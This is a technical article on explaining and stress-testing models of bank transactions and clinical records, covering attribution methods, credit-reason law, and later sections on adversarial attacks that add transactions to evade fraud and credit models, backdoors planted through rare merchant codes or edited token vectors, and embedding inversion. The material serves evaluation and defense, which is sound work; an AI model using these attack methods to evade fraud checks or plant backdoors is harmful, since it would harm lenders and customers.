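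Finding the direction is the harder part. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) takes the difference in activations between a run on the real input and a run with the sensitive attribute changed, then tries different strengths to balance fairness against accuracy. Most payment histories have no sex field to change. The life2vec model's input has one, but changing only that token leaves the person's job, income and diagnoses as they were, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate what the rest of the record reveals about sex. *No Training Wheels* (2025) suggests a method for classifiers that needs no edited histories. It compares average activations between groups that have the same correct answer but differ in the unwanted attribute. A bank that knew its customers' sex could compare activations for men and women who had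 all repaid.

If the bank then wanted to remove that direction, it could change the weights of the head once instead of intervening on live scores. If the head computes *u·z* + *c* from the embedding *z*, removing a direction *d* of length one gives *u*·(*z* − (*d·z*)*d*) + *c*, which equals (*u* − (*u·d*)*d*)·*z* + *c*. The bank can therefore replace *u* with *u* − (*u·d*)*d* and validate the result like any other new version of the model.

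*Fair on the Surface?* (2026), a study of recommenders built on language models, reports that removing a gender direction reduced the measured bias in the activations as intended, but the recommendations for the different groups diverged further. A lender that removed such a direction from its own model would still have to compare refusals and defaults for men and women before and after the change.

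## Explaining a single decision

A lender can compare its refusals for men and women and still be unable to tell one applicant why it refused her. Risk and clinical teams usually explain single decisions with attribution, which gives each event or field a share of the score. A tool from language-model research is therefore worth adopting here only if it improves on attribution.

### Sharing out a score

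The most common method uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are events and the payoff is the score. Let *v*(*S*) be the score when the model receives the events in the set *S* and neutral replacements for all the others. The Shapley value of event *i* is the average, over every order in which the events could be added, of

*v*(events added before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(events added before *i*).

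With two events there are only two orders. Suppose a fraud model gives the invented card these scores:

| Payments the model receives | Fraud score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3% |
| The €1 charge only | 5% |
| The €899 purchase only | 31% |
| Both | 73% |

The charge gets ½(5 − 3) + ½(73 − 31) = 22 points and the purchase gets ½(31 − 3) + ½(73 − 5) = 48, which add up to the full 70-point rise. Alone, the charge adds only 2 points and the purchase adds 28. The other 40 points appear only when both are present, and the method splits them equally between the two. An analyst who sees only "€1 charge: 22 points" can't tell that the charge adds little without the purchase.

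A history of *m* events has 2^*m* possible subsets, about a million for 20 events. KernelSHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) estimates Shapley values from a random sample of these subsets. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues at the fraud-prevention company Feedzai adapted it to sequences in *TimeSHAP* (2020). They applied it to a model that detected bank account takeovers. The model was a recurrent network, which reads events one at a time and carries a memory forward.

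The median history that the model flagged had about 139 events, far too many to compute exact values within a limit of 32,000 sets. TimeSHAP therefore first splits the history into an older part and a newer part, and treats each as one player. It moves the split back in time until the older part's value falls below 0.025, then keeps that part as a single player. This cut the median from 139 players to 14. Bento and colleagues could then compute exact values for 58% of histories, up from 10%.

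On average, the latest event accounted for only 41% of the score. In one case with a score of 0.84, the transaction under review contributed 0.001, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A login and several transactions had followed that change, a pattern fraud analysts know from stolen accounts. The attributions also gave a lot of weight to the client's age. A later audit found more false alarms for older clients, though the attributions themselves did not establish unfair treatment.

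However, the values were unstable even after the shortening, with a standard deviation over ten repeat runs of 0.98 times their mean. Events with tiny values may account for much of this, but a bank that wants to name the top few reasons should check that a second run gives the same ones.

### Gradients and attention

If the bank has access to the network's internals, it can use integrated gradients, which needs far fewer runs. The method moves the input in a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x* and computes

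IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × (average of ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* along the line).

These contributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). For *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 3), the average gradient is 1.5 for *x*₁ and 1 for *x*₂. Multiplying each gradient by the change in its variable gives 3 for both, so the joint effect of 6 is again split equally.

Token codes have no intermediate values, so researchers interpolate between the vectors that represent the codes. The baseline determines what the result means. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests two baselines on hospital records. With a vector of zeros, the method measures how much it matters that a measurement exists, and with the variable's median value, it measures how much it matters that the result was unusual. For the €899 purchase, a zero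 baseline would measure how much it matters that the customer paid at all, while a median baseline would measure how much the size of the payment matters.

Attention maps take even less computation, because a transformer computes its attention weights anyway. A large weight on an event means a position took in a lot of information from it, but later layers may not use that information. Bento and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether attention explains a model's behavior at all. In the TabPFN experiments described earlier, removing a head with sharply focused attention hardly changed the predictions.

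### Correlated events and impossible histories

Suppose a customer's history contains twelve monthly salary payments, and any one of them is enough for a model to lower the predicted default risk by 12 points. Each payment gets a Shapley value of 1 point, so a list of the most important events may leave out the salary. Deleting any single payment does not change the prediction either. Treating all twelve payments as one player credits the salary with the full 12 points, but somebody has to know in advance that the payments belong together.

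Replacing events causes a different problem, because TimeSHAP fills each gap with the average event from the training data. In Feedzai's data, about 70% of events were logins, 20% transactions and 10% changes to account settings, so the average event is a mix of all three that no client could produce. TimeSHAP may run the model on thousands of these impossible histories, and its explanation averages the model's responses to all of them.

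Filling gaps with realistic events creates the opposite error. Suppose a fraud model ignores one-euro charges and uses only the amount of the last payment. If the attribution method hides the last payment and replaces it with what usually follows a one-euro charge, the replacement will often be large and the score will rise. The charge gets credit even though the model never used it. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst knows how the method filled the gaps.

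### A state-space model of bank transactions

Some researchers look for explanations in the model's own mechanism. Palagin (2026), in *User-Centric Modeling of Transactional Sequences with Explainable State Space Models*, used Mamba, a network that updates a fixed-size memory *h* at each event. In simplified form, the update is

*hₜ* = exp(Δ*ₜA*)*hₜ*₋₁ + Δ*ₜBxₜ*,

where *A* is negative. The network computes the step Δ*ₜ* from the event itself. A large step erases more of the old memory and writes more of the new event, so a plot of Δ*ₜ* shows which events changed the memory most.

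Palagin combined Mamba with CoLES, a customer embedding that another network learns by matching parts of the same history. The embedding served either as the initial memory or as an extra first event:

| Model | Customer's age group (accuracy) | Bank product purchases (mean ROC-AUC) | Online purchase within a week (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLES with a linear head | 0.321 | 0.703 | 0.641 |
| Mamba | 0.354 | 0.711 | 0.692 |
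| Mamba, CoLES as initial memory | 0.386 | 0.737 | 0.695 |
| Mamba, CoLES as first event | 0.384 | 0.727 | 0.699 |

The combinations did best on all three tasks. The comparison includes no transformer or tree-based model, so it doesn't show whether a bank would lose accuracy by choosing Mamba for its maps. On the age task, guessing among four equally common groups gives an accuracy of 0.25, so even the best model is a weak predictor of age.

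On both bank datasets, the normalized step stayed between 0.75 and 1.0, so the model updated its memory about equally at every transaction. In the online shopping data, the step dipped sharply at some events. Palagin interprets these dips as the model ignoring casual browsing in favor of purchases and items added to a basket. Integrated gradients gave the three transaction fields in the age task nearly equal importance, at 0.33 to 0.35 each. For bank products, currency was the most important field, at 0.154, which Palagin takes as a sign that customers with foreign-currency payments tend to hold particular products.

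These interpretations rest on 16 test customers per dataset. Only about 0.3% of cases are positive for each of the four bank products, so a random sample of 16 would probably contain no buyer. A table of purchases by currency would test the currency claim better. The step also measures only how much an event changed the memory, not whether the head used the change. Palagin could test that by deleting events at the peaks and at the dips and comparing the effects on the score, but reports no test that removes the highlighted events. Even if it is correct, a nearly flat map would not help a refused customer much.

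### Clinical patterns with a time window

An hourly record of 135 variables over a 48-hour stay in intensive care has 6,480 cells, and ordinary attribution methods score each cell separately. Doctors think in patterns that last for hours and involve several measurements, such as high lactate while a patient is receiving drugs to raise blood pressure. Yeo and colleagues built a sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose features are patterns of this kind.

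They first arrange the model's activations in a grid of hours and variables. Each of the 1,280 SAE features then has a short list of variables, at most three in the decoder, and up to four time windows. A window is a bell curve,

*g*(*t*) = exp(−(*t* − *μ*)²/2*σ*²),

with its center *μ* and width *σ* computed for each patient. The feature counts only inside the windows that the SAE selects, and the SAE has to rebuild the whole grid from 128 windows per patient. Its training includes terms that spread the windows out and keep each feature's variables within one organ system.

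To find out which features affected a prediction, Yeo and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained a separate selector, which gives most weight to the windows that mattered for each patient. The selected windows should reproduce the model's original prediction, and removing them should change it. As a check, they removed features in the selector's order of importance. Removing the top 26 changed the predicted probability by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 when they removed 26 of the selected features at random.

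The tests used two intensive-care datasets from one hospital, with 28,626 and 46,140 stays, and covered three predictions: death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than a week. The five model designs were a transformer on binned values, the same transformer with pretraining, and three published models called HyMaTE, BAT and STraTS.

### The faithfulness score

The main measure was AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. A tester removes the events an explanation ranks highest, starting with the top 10%, then 20%, and so on up to half, and records how far the prediction moves each time. AOPC summarizes these changes, so a value of 0.086 means a typical shift of about 9 percentage points. A random ranking scores close to zero.

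"Removing" an event can mean deleting it, replacing it with the variable's median, or replacing it with the same patient's nearest reading of that variable. Yeo and colleagues chose the nearest reading for their headline result because it makes the most realistic records. The choice changes the winner:

| Model design | Nearest reading | Deletion | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Temporal Island SAE 0.086 (next 0.063) | Temporal Island SAE 0.197 (next 0.191) | Integrated gradients 0.100 (SAE 0.092) |
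| Transformer, pretrained | Temporal Island SAE 0.076 (next 0.054) | Temporal Island SAE 0.071 (next 0.069) | Integrated gradients 0.086 (SAE 0.071) |
| HyMaTE | Temporal Island SAE 0.097 (next 0.062) | Attention 0.143 (SAE 0.118) | Temporal Island SAE 0.099 (next 0.098) |
| BAT | Temporal Island SAE 0.043 (next 0.037) | TSR 0.100 (SAE 0.081) | TSR 0.071 (SAE 0.047) |
| STraTS | TSR 0.071 (SAE 0.016) | Dynamask 0.252 (SAE 0.067) | Integrated gradients 0.106 (SAE 0.015) |

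TSR is a gradient method that rescales its scores over time, and Dynamask learns which inputs to mask. The new SAE wins on four of five designs with the nearest reading, two with deletion and one with the median. Three of those wins are practically ties.

Each test favors explanations that measure importance the way the test does. Integrated gradients used the median as its baseline and does best when the test also replaces events with the median. The nearest-reading test can't detect when a model relies on a stable value. If a patient's blood pressure was dangerously low for two days, replacing one low reading with the next changes nothing, however much the model relies on it. A bank that replaced one rent payment with the previous one would have the same problem. The selector also has an advantage over the gradient methods, because its training rewards something close to what the test measures.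 That can't fully explain its results, since the same selection objective applied to the raw activations reached only 0.038.

TimeSHAP scored between 0.009 and 0.029 with the nearest reading, which is not much better than random. This is only weak evidence against using it for fraud, because Yeo and colleagues had to adapt it to records where each event is a single measurement.

The new method failed on STraTS, and Yeo and colleagues attribute the failure to that model's design, which doesn't keep information about each variable in its own place. A bank would face a similar difficulty with EventGPT's averaged event vectors. It would also need a different grid, perhaps of weeks and merchant categories, and the method has not been tried on histories longer than 48 hours.

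AOPC tests the ranking of events but not the names of the features. A language model wrote the names, and four experienced clinicians rated 30 of them on a five-point scale. The clinicians' average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, where 4 means mostly accurate. Pairs of clinicians agreed only weakly to moderately (weighted kappa of 0.11 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement). Six of the names received a 2 from at least one clinician. Some of these specified a cause, such as cardiogenic shock, when the feature's variables could not distinguish it from other kinds of shock. The clinicians judged the names on the same examples that the language model used to write them.

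Much of the practical benefit came from the names. One language model wrote explanations for individual patients and another judged them. For reasoning about clinical concepts, explanations based on the SAE beat those based on integrated gradients by 33 to 15, with two ties. Without the names, the SAE no longer had a clear advantage.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give its principal reasons. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a lender can't just cite its internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The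 lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, and according to the comment, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender may not omit a principal reason, even one with no obvious link to creditworthiness, such as the age of a car.

The CFPB accepts several ways of choosing the reasons for a refusal based on a score. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who barely passed, or furthest below all applicants. In this invented example, higher points are better:

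| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 55 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, the applicant is 15 points short on savings and 10 on payment history. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 18 and 25, so the main reason changes from savings to payment history. The CFPB accepts either comparison. When a score is a simple sum of points, Shapley values equal these gaps exactly, as long as the replacement values come from the same comparison group. A transformer's score depends on combinations of events, so this equivalence no longer holds. The CFPB also allows other methods with "substantially similar" results, but for a transformer it is unclear what the results should be similar to.

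The CFPB once gave more specific advice on AI. One circular, quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, said that a lender can't excuse itself because its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. Another told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if the listed reasons weren't the real ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, but the regulation and its official interpretation don't depend on them. The CFPB narrowed Regulation B in April 2026. According to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, the changes concern liability for unequal effects, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programs. They took effect on July 21, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. None of these changes removes the duty to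 give specific reasons, which still applied in December 2026.

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation. The leading case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling of February 27, 2025 requires the company responsible for the assessment to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be appropriate. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides what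 the person may see.

A later ruling, Brillen Rottler, dealt with abusive requests for personal data. Arthur Cox's *Brillen Rottler* describes a related European Commission proposal from November 2025 that would let companies refuse or charge for requests they have reasonable grounds to consider abusive.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers many of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring of individuals, but the list excludes systems that detect financial fraud. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Those duties are in Chapter III, but Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it is unclear whether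 a refused borrower can already use the right.

Two cases before the Court of Justice involve Article 86. One concerns automated phone bills (EUR-Lex, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). The other, C-245/25, includes a question about whether an expert's check of an AI result satisfies the right to an explanation (quoted by EU Law Radar). Smith argued in May, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026), that neither case could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86.

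### An SAE feature as a stated reason

No US or EU authority appears to have considered whether a lender could cite an SAE feature as a reason for a credit decision. "Feature 2187" would not be an acceptable reason, so the feature needs an accurate name. Suppose a feature is active when regular deposits stop, and it raises the predicted default risk. The accurate reason is "irregular deposits". The closest entry on the CFPB's sample form, "temporary or irregular employment", could be wrong, because the model had data on deposits, not employment, and the applicant may have a steady job and a new account at another bank.

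The list of reasons also has to be complete. With a linear head, the lender can split a score exactly. If the SAE rebuilds the embedding *z* with an error *e*, then

*u·z* + *c* = (*c* + *u·b*) + *f*₁(*u·d*₁) + *f*₂(*u·d*₂) + … + *u·e*.

A lender can compare each feature's term with its average among applicants who barely passed, as the CFPB suggests for ordinary scores. Suppose a refused applicant's log-odds of default are 1.5 higher than that group's average, with 0.6 from irregular deposits, 0.4 from cash advances and 0.5 from the error term. The error term is the second-largest contribution, but it has no named feature behind it, so the lender may be leaving out a principal reason.

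Retraining could change the reasons too. When Yeo and colleagues retrained their whole method with new random seeds, 77% of matched features shared at least two of their three main variables. But the features' strengths across patients correlated at only 0.41, and agreement on which features mattered most for a prediction was 0.40, where 1 is perfect and random matching gives 0.07. Two equally good dictionaries could therefore give one applicant different reasons for the same refusal. Choices were much more consistent when they retrained only the selector on a fixed dictionary, which is another reason to keep the original dictionary.

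A lender can more safely use the SAE feature to find a possible reason, then state that reason in terms of the applicant's record. If the feature points to irregular deposits, the lender can check that they stopped in March, add plausible monthly deposits from March onward, and run the model again. If the applicant then passes, the lender has evidence that the missing deposits affected the decision. It also has the kind of comparison that the Court of Justice of the European Union considers appropriate. The letter can cite the missing deposits without mentioning the SAE.

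## Red-teaming a model that reads events

An applicant who knows she was denied a loan because of irregular deposits can arrange regular ones before she applies again. She might do so by finding steadier work or by moving the same €500 back and forth between two accounts. If the model treats both the same way, someone can exploit it. Red-teamers try to find such weaknesses before applicants and thieves do.

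Red-teamers of language models write prompts by hand, or have other language models write them and grade the replies. Any string is a valid prompt, a failed attempt wastes almost no time or money, and harmful replies are usually easy to recognize.

A card thief, by contrast, controls new payments on a stolen card but not the owner's earlier ones. Each attempt costs money or takes time, and may get the card blocked. The model fails when it gives a score on the wrong side of a cutoff, and a fraud score of 4% looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

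In credit, changing the history can also change the right answer. If a borrower saves €200 a month for half a year to lower her risk score, she has €1,200 in reserve and may be less likely to default. The lower score is then correct. A credit test therefore needs changes that leave the real risk the same, such as sending money out of an account and back. Fraud tests avoid this problem because a payment with a stolen card is fraudulent whatever other events are in the history.

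### Specifying a test

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these three parts to test forecasting models. A test of a payment model also needs a price for each change and a limit on the number of tries.

Which fields an attacker can change depends on who the attacker is. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a loan applicant can influence the stated income and the loan's purpose and amount, but not credit-bureau records or the lender's internal risk scores. Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. An insider may have its weights, and a competitor might train a similar model on similar customers, but most attackers see only whether a payment goes through.

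For the invented card, with its €1 charge and €899 purchase, an evaluator might write this specification:

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Test cases | 1,000 confirmed frauds that the model stops, with the owners' earlier payments |
| Attacker's goal | Complete the same purchase with a fraud score below the 50% cutoff |
| Fixed | The owner's payments and all fields that the bank fills in |
| Allowed changes | Up to two extra payments in the preceding 24 hours, at real shops and at prices they charge |
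| Cost | At most €30 in extra payments |
| Knowledge | Only "approved" or "refused" |
| Tries | Five per card |
| Comparison | Five random allowed changes per card |

Suppose an extra payment can take 120 forms, from five kinds of shop, four amounts and six time slots. An evaluator can then add one payment in 120 ways and two in 7,260 ways, so each case has 7,381 versions, including the original. The evaluator can run them all. If none scores below 50%, no attack within this specification works on that case, which is a firmer result than prompt testers can usually get. With ten extra payments, there would be over 200 trillion versions, and the evaluator would have to search for successful attacks instead of running every version.

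The evaluator should report the full search and the five-try attack separately. Suppose 140 of the 1,000 purchases can get through with some allowed change, a five-try search succeeds on 30, and random changes succeed on 25. The model then has a real weakness, but a thief who doesn't know the model could exploit little of it, and the five-try search does only slightly better than random changes.

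### Attacks on bank histories

An early broad test came from Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*. They used four datasets from three financial institutions and small neural networks that predicted a client's age group, departure or default. In one realistic version of the attack, they could only add transactions to the end of a history. They chose the additions using gradients, either from the target model itself or from a substitute trained on other clients. The table gives the share of predictions that changed:

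| Prediction | Transactions added | Full access | Substitute of the same design | Substitute of another design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first dataset | 4 | 100% | 53% | 70% |
| Age group, second dataset | 4 | 95% | 81% | 20% |
| Client leaving | 4 | 65% | 54% | 57% |
| Default | 6 | 86% | 56% | 36% |

The last column also has a different target network, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Fursov and colleagues say that changing about two transactions misleads a model at least 80% of the time, but their results support this only on the second age dataset. When they added two transactions, their best attack changed 88% of predictions on that dataset, 55% on the first age dataset and 45% on the dataset for predicting which clients leave. On the first age dataset, the target model was right only 56% of the time, so some of the changes may have corrected errors.

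Limiting the amount of an added transaction, with caps from 300 to 100,000 currency units, made no consistent difference to the attacks. The models apparently relied mostly on the merchant category. A spending limit would do little to protect such a model, because the attacker could use small payments.

Fursov and colleagues also trained a detector for manipulated histories. It recognized added transactions with 97–100% accuracy, but only for attacks like those in its training data. Half of its test cases were manipulated, whereas manipulation would be rare in a bank. If one history in 10,000 is manipulated and the detector is wrong 1% of the time, it raises about 100 false alarms for every real case.

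*Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition in which 58 participants in the attack track submitted 649 solutions against a recurrent network that predicted credit default. An attack could change up to ten of a client's 300 or more transactions, with amounts in the normal range for the merchant category. Participants had full access to the model, and within roughly two weeks the best attack cut its ROC-AUC from about 0.69 to 0.25. At 0.25, the model ranks a random defaulter as safer than a random good payer three times out of four. In the later rounds, participants attacked one another's models without seeing them, and ROC-AUC fell by only about 0.05 on average.

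That average includes weak attacks, while a bank has to worry about the strongest one. On the other hand, ROC-AUC also falls when an attack makes reliable customers look risky, which no borrower would want. So neither figure measures how many bad loans a lender would approve.

After the competition, the organizers compared several defenses. These are the ROC-AUC values for four of the models:

| Model | No attack | Ten random changes | Attack built on the network | Attack built on the trees |
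|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.396 | 0.692 |
| Network averaged over nine random samples of each history | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.705 | 0.711 |
| Boosted trees on 400 engineered variables | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.378 |
| Several tree models with a filter for suspicious transactions | 0.753 | 0.746 | 0.756 | 0.716 |

Random changes do little damage, so the attacks work because the changes are well chosen. The attacks also transfer poorly between the network and the trees, which supports the organizers' advice to keep a model secret.

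The averaged network is surprisingly robust, given that each sample keeps 90% of the transactions and so includes about nine of the ten changed ones. This is probably because the procedure also shuffles the transactions. Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that order can be ignored in this dataset. The same defense would remove information from a model that relies on order, such as a fraud model that detects a test charge followed by a purchase.

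The filter's results are less certain because its developers trained it on examples of attacks and the comparison includes no attack designed to get past it. A thief who knew about the filter would try to design one.

### Tables and forecasts

Zeng and colleagues show how much a result can depend on how the test constrains the attack. They attacked models on static financial records, including a large set of loans. An attack succeeded only if it changed the model's decision and left the record valid. For example, the monthly installment had to match the amount, interest rate and term. When they searched freely and discarded invalid records afterwards, 3.7 successes remained on average. Enforcing the installment rule during the search raised the number to 2,071. Also restricting the search to fields that an applicant can change raised it to 2,832, probably because the search no longer broke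 rules that involve the other fields.

On a dataset of online payments, the same restriction cut successful attacks from 94 to 4, because the attacker couldn't control most of the informative fields. A bank could therefore gain some protection by relying more on fields that customers can't edit.

On the loans, the attack lowered PR-AUC, an accuracy measure for rare positives, from 0.308 to 0.105. With a default rate of 20%, ranking every defaulter as safer than every good payer would give about 0.107, so the attack did practically as much damage as possible. Training on attacked examples raised the score under attack to 0.316, while clipping extreme values didn't help. The limit on the attack's changes was a distance in rescaled units, which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge doesn't represent money.

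Pretraining does not seem to protect tabular models. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked TabPFN v2 and a similar model, TabICL, with full access and rules for valid records. They measured the share of true positives that each model still recognized, before and after the attack:

| Model | Loan defaults | Intensive-care outcomes | Phishing links |
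|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 60% → 9% | 71% → 31% | 97% → 25% |
| TabICL | 60% → 10% | 76% → 31% | 97% → 20% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 68% → 10% | 80% → 36% | 97% → 16% |
| STG (a network that selects its inputs) | 66% → 53% | 78% → 64% | 93% → 57% |

Attackers may be able to mislead TabPFN without access to it. Loan records built to mislead another small network, VIME, left TabPFN v2 with 10%, about as low as the direct attack did. Records built to mislead STG left it with 52%. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) studies the same kind of transfer on card payments, including transfer to a model that has no gradients.

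TabPFN works from example rows, so its users can defend it without retraining. Djilani and colleagues replaced some example rows with attacked versions, which raised the share of loan defaults recognized under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. STG reached 81.5% after training on attacked records, more than the 66% it had recognized with no attack. A model can recognize more defaulters by labeling more people as defaulters, which may have happened here, so these figures need to be reported with the false alarms.

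Zhang and colleagues tested six forecasting models. An attack that used gradients to make small changes to the input raised the error of one model, TimesFM, to as much as 50 times its normal level. Another attack, which used only the model's forecasts, raised it to at most about five times normal. Chronos tokenizes its input, which blocks the direct use of gradients, but the second attack still raised its error by 5% to 111%, depending on the dataset. Binning amounts in payment models may offer similar protection against gradient attacks, but not against a tester who tries every bin.

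The points just before the forecast were the most vulnerable, and in a card history those are the payments a thief makes. Zhang and colleagues also found that extending the input from 128 to 512 points increased the error under attack more than sevenfold. But the attacker could change half of the points, so the longer input allowed 256 changes instead of 64. A longer card history doesn't allow more changes for a thief who can make only two payments.

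None of these studies attacks a large pretrained payment model. *Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a pretrained fraud model trained to keep its scores stable when amounts, times and descriptions change within plausible limits. Those limits are hard to set because a change from €19 to €899 is plausible for many shops but should often change the score.

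### Corrupted training histories

Revolut tested PRAGMA on six tasks, including fraud and credit scoring, so an attacker who tampered with its pretraining data could affect all six. For example, they could plant a backdoor, a rare pattern that triggers an answer the attacker chose while the model otherwise behaves normally.

Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, planted backdoors in models that predicted bank clients' departure, age group or marital status. They added rare merchant codes to 10% of the training histories and gave those histories the wrong label. The attack often worked with one to three codes but sometimes failed, for example against a transformer trained on the departure data.

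Two other methods require control over the model itself, which a dishonest supplier might have. The first adds a separate output for histories that contain the trigger. That output gave the planted answer in 95% to almost 100% of cases, while accuracy on ordinary histories stayed within about two percentage points of a clean model's.

The second method changes only the vectors for two rare codes in a finished model, so a bank that compared the old and new versions on customers without those codes would find identical predictions. On the marital-status data, these models gave the planted answer 82–86% of the time. The planted answer is always the opposite of the true one, so a clean model would match it about 37% of the time. On the other two datasets, the rate ranged from 41% to 76%, and some of the backdoors barely worked.

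These results don't establish that a backdoor would spread from a shared model. Ermilova and colleagues trained a separate network for each task, and their attack on the data relied on false labels, which next-event pretraining doesn't use. Scale is another obstacle, because ten percent of Revolut's 26 million user records is 2.6 million histories, far more than a few dishonest customers could supply. An employee or a data supplier might have enough access, though. Ostroukhov and colleagues kept outliers and rare values in PRAGMA's event data to preserve the full variety of real behavior, so planted patterns would remain too.

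A bank can search for simple triggers by trying every token. EventGPT's vocabulary has 12,828 tokens, so testing each one in the last event of 1,000 ordinary histories takes about 13 million runs, which is feasible for a small model. A token that pushes nearly all scores in the same direction deserves investigation. Testing every pair of tokens would take more than 80 billion runs, so this search can't rule out triggers that combine tokens. Developers can also plant flaws to test whether auditors detect them.

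### What an embedding reveals

Storing customer embeddings for reuse, as Burakov does, creates more copies that someone could steal. An attacker may be able to reconstruct the input from these embeddings (inversion), even though the numbers look anonymous.

Inverting text embeddings can recover the exact wording. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested this on texts of 60 to 80 characters. From one commercial model's embeddings, they reconstructed 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and any leading or trailing spaces.

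Embeddings of data other than text can also reveal what they encode. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) reports that sequences of 15 to 50 DNA letters reconstructed from the model Evo 2's embeddings were, on average, over 90% similar to the originals. Shorter sequences were generally easier to recover. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) finds that exposed embeddings in recommenders can reveal which item they represent, which can help an attacker identify the user.

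A payment embedding may compress hundreds of events into 384 numbers, so exact reconstruction is probably harder. But an attacker may need only one fact, such as a payment to a fertility clinic. None of these studies inverts payment embeddings, but EventGPT's public weights and data would allow a first test. A researcher could train a decoder on some clients' embeddings, then measure whether it recovers more of other clients' merchant codes than guessing the most common codes would.

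Interpretability tools can make leaked embeddings easier to exploit. Kozaczuk and colleagues name sparse autoencoder features in plain language, then search for people by description. Someone who stole a company's embeddings and its dictionary of named features could search for new parents without anyone's purchase history.

A model can also reveal its training data through its predictions. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested EHRMamba2, an event model that they could check against its training records from the MIMIC-IV hospital dataset. They gave it the start of a patient's record, without codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and measured how well its simulated futures predicted that diagnosis:

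| Diagnosis | ROC-AUC, basic attributes only | ROC-AUC, first 50 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Substance abuse | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Mental health | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The improvement doesn't prove memorization, because 50 codes contain legitimate clues. In one case, the model predicted HIV after a very low count of certain immune cells, which is a reasonable inference. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of simulations for a 48-year-old with a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues flag this as a possible leak, although falls and alcohol abuse are related.

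To distinguish memorization from inference, researchers changed the patient's age and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. Because age is itself a risk factor, a changed prediction could reflect either. A clearer control would repeat the test on similar patients outside the training data. Better predictions for the training patients would be evidence of memorization.

Other tests looked more reassuring. An attempt to tell which of 10,000 patients were in the training data found no significant difference. Probes on the embeddings predicted the sensitive diagnoses with a ROC-AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. But the same model's simulations reached 0.72 to 0.75 from 50 codes, so its internal state must contain relevant information that the probe, or the embedding it used, probably missed. A similar result at a bank wouldn't show that its embeddings are safe to share.

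### Agents and generated test cases

Language-model agents can automate much of chatbot red-teaming, but a simple program already searches well for attacks on event models. Zaytsev and colleagues' attack tries 1,000 replacement transactions at each step and keeps the most damaging one, so ten changes take about 10,000 model runs per history. The program can measure progress by the model's score, so it doesn't need a second model to judge harm, as it might with a chatbot's replies.

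An agent could use knowledge of how fraud works to suggest schemes that a search over single payments would miss, or to notice that a proposed purchase makes no sense. It would need decoded records to do this. Its suggestions would also need checking, because a language model can describe a convincing fraud that no thief would commit. The competition involved people and ordinary search programs, so its results provide little evidence about agents. A bank could compare an agent with a search program by giving both the same budget and number of runs, then counting the distinct weaknesses that its fraud analysts confirm for each.

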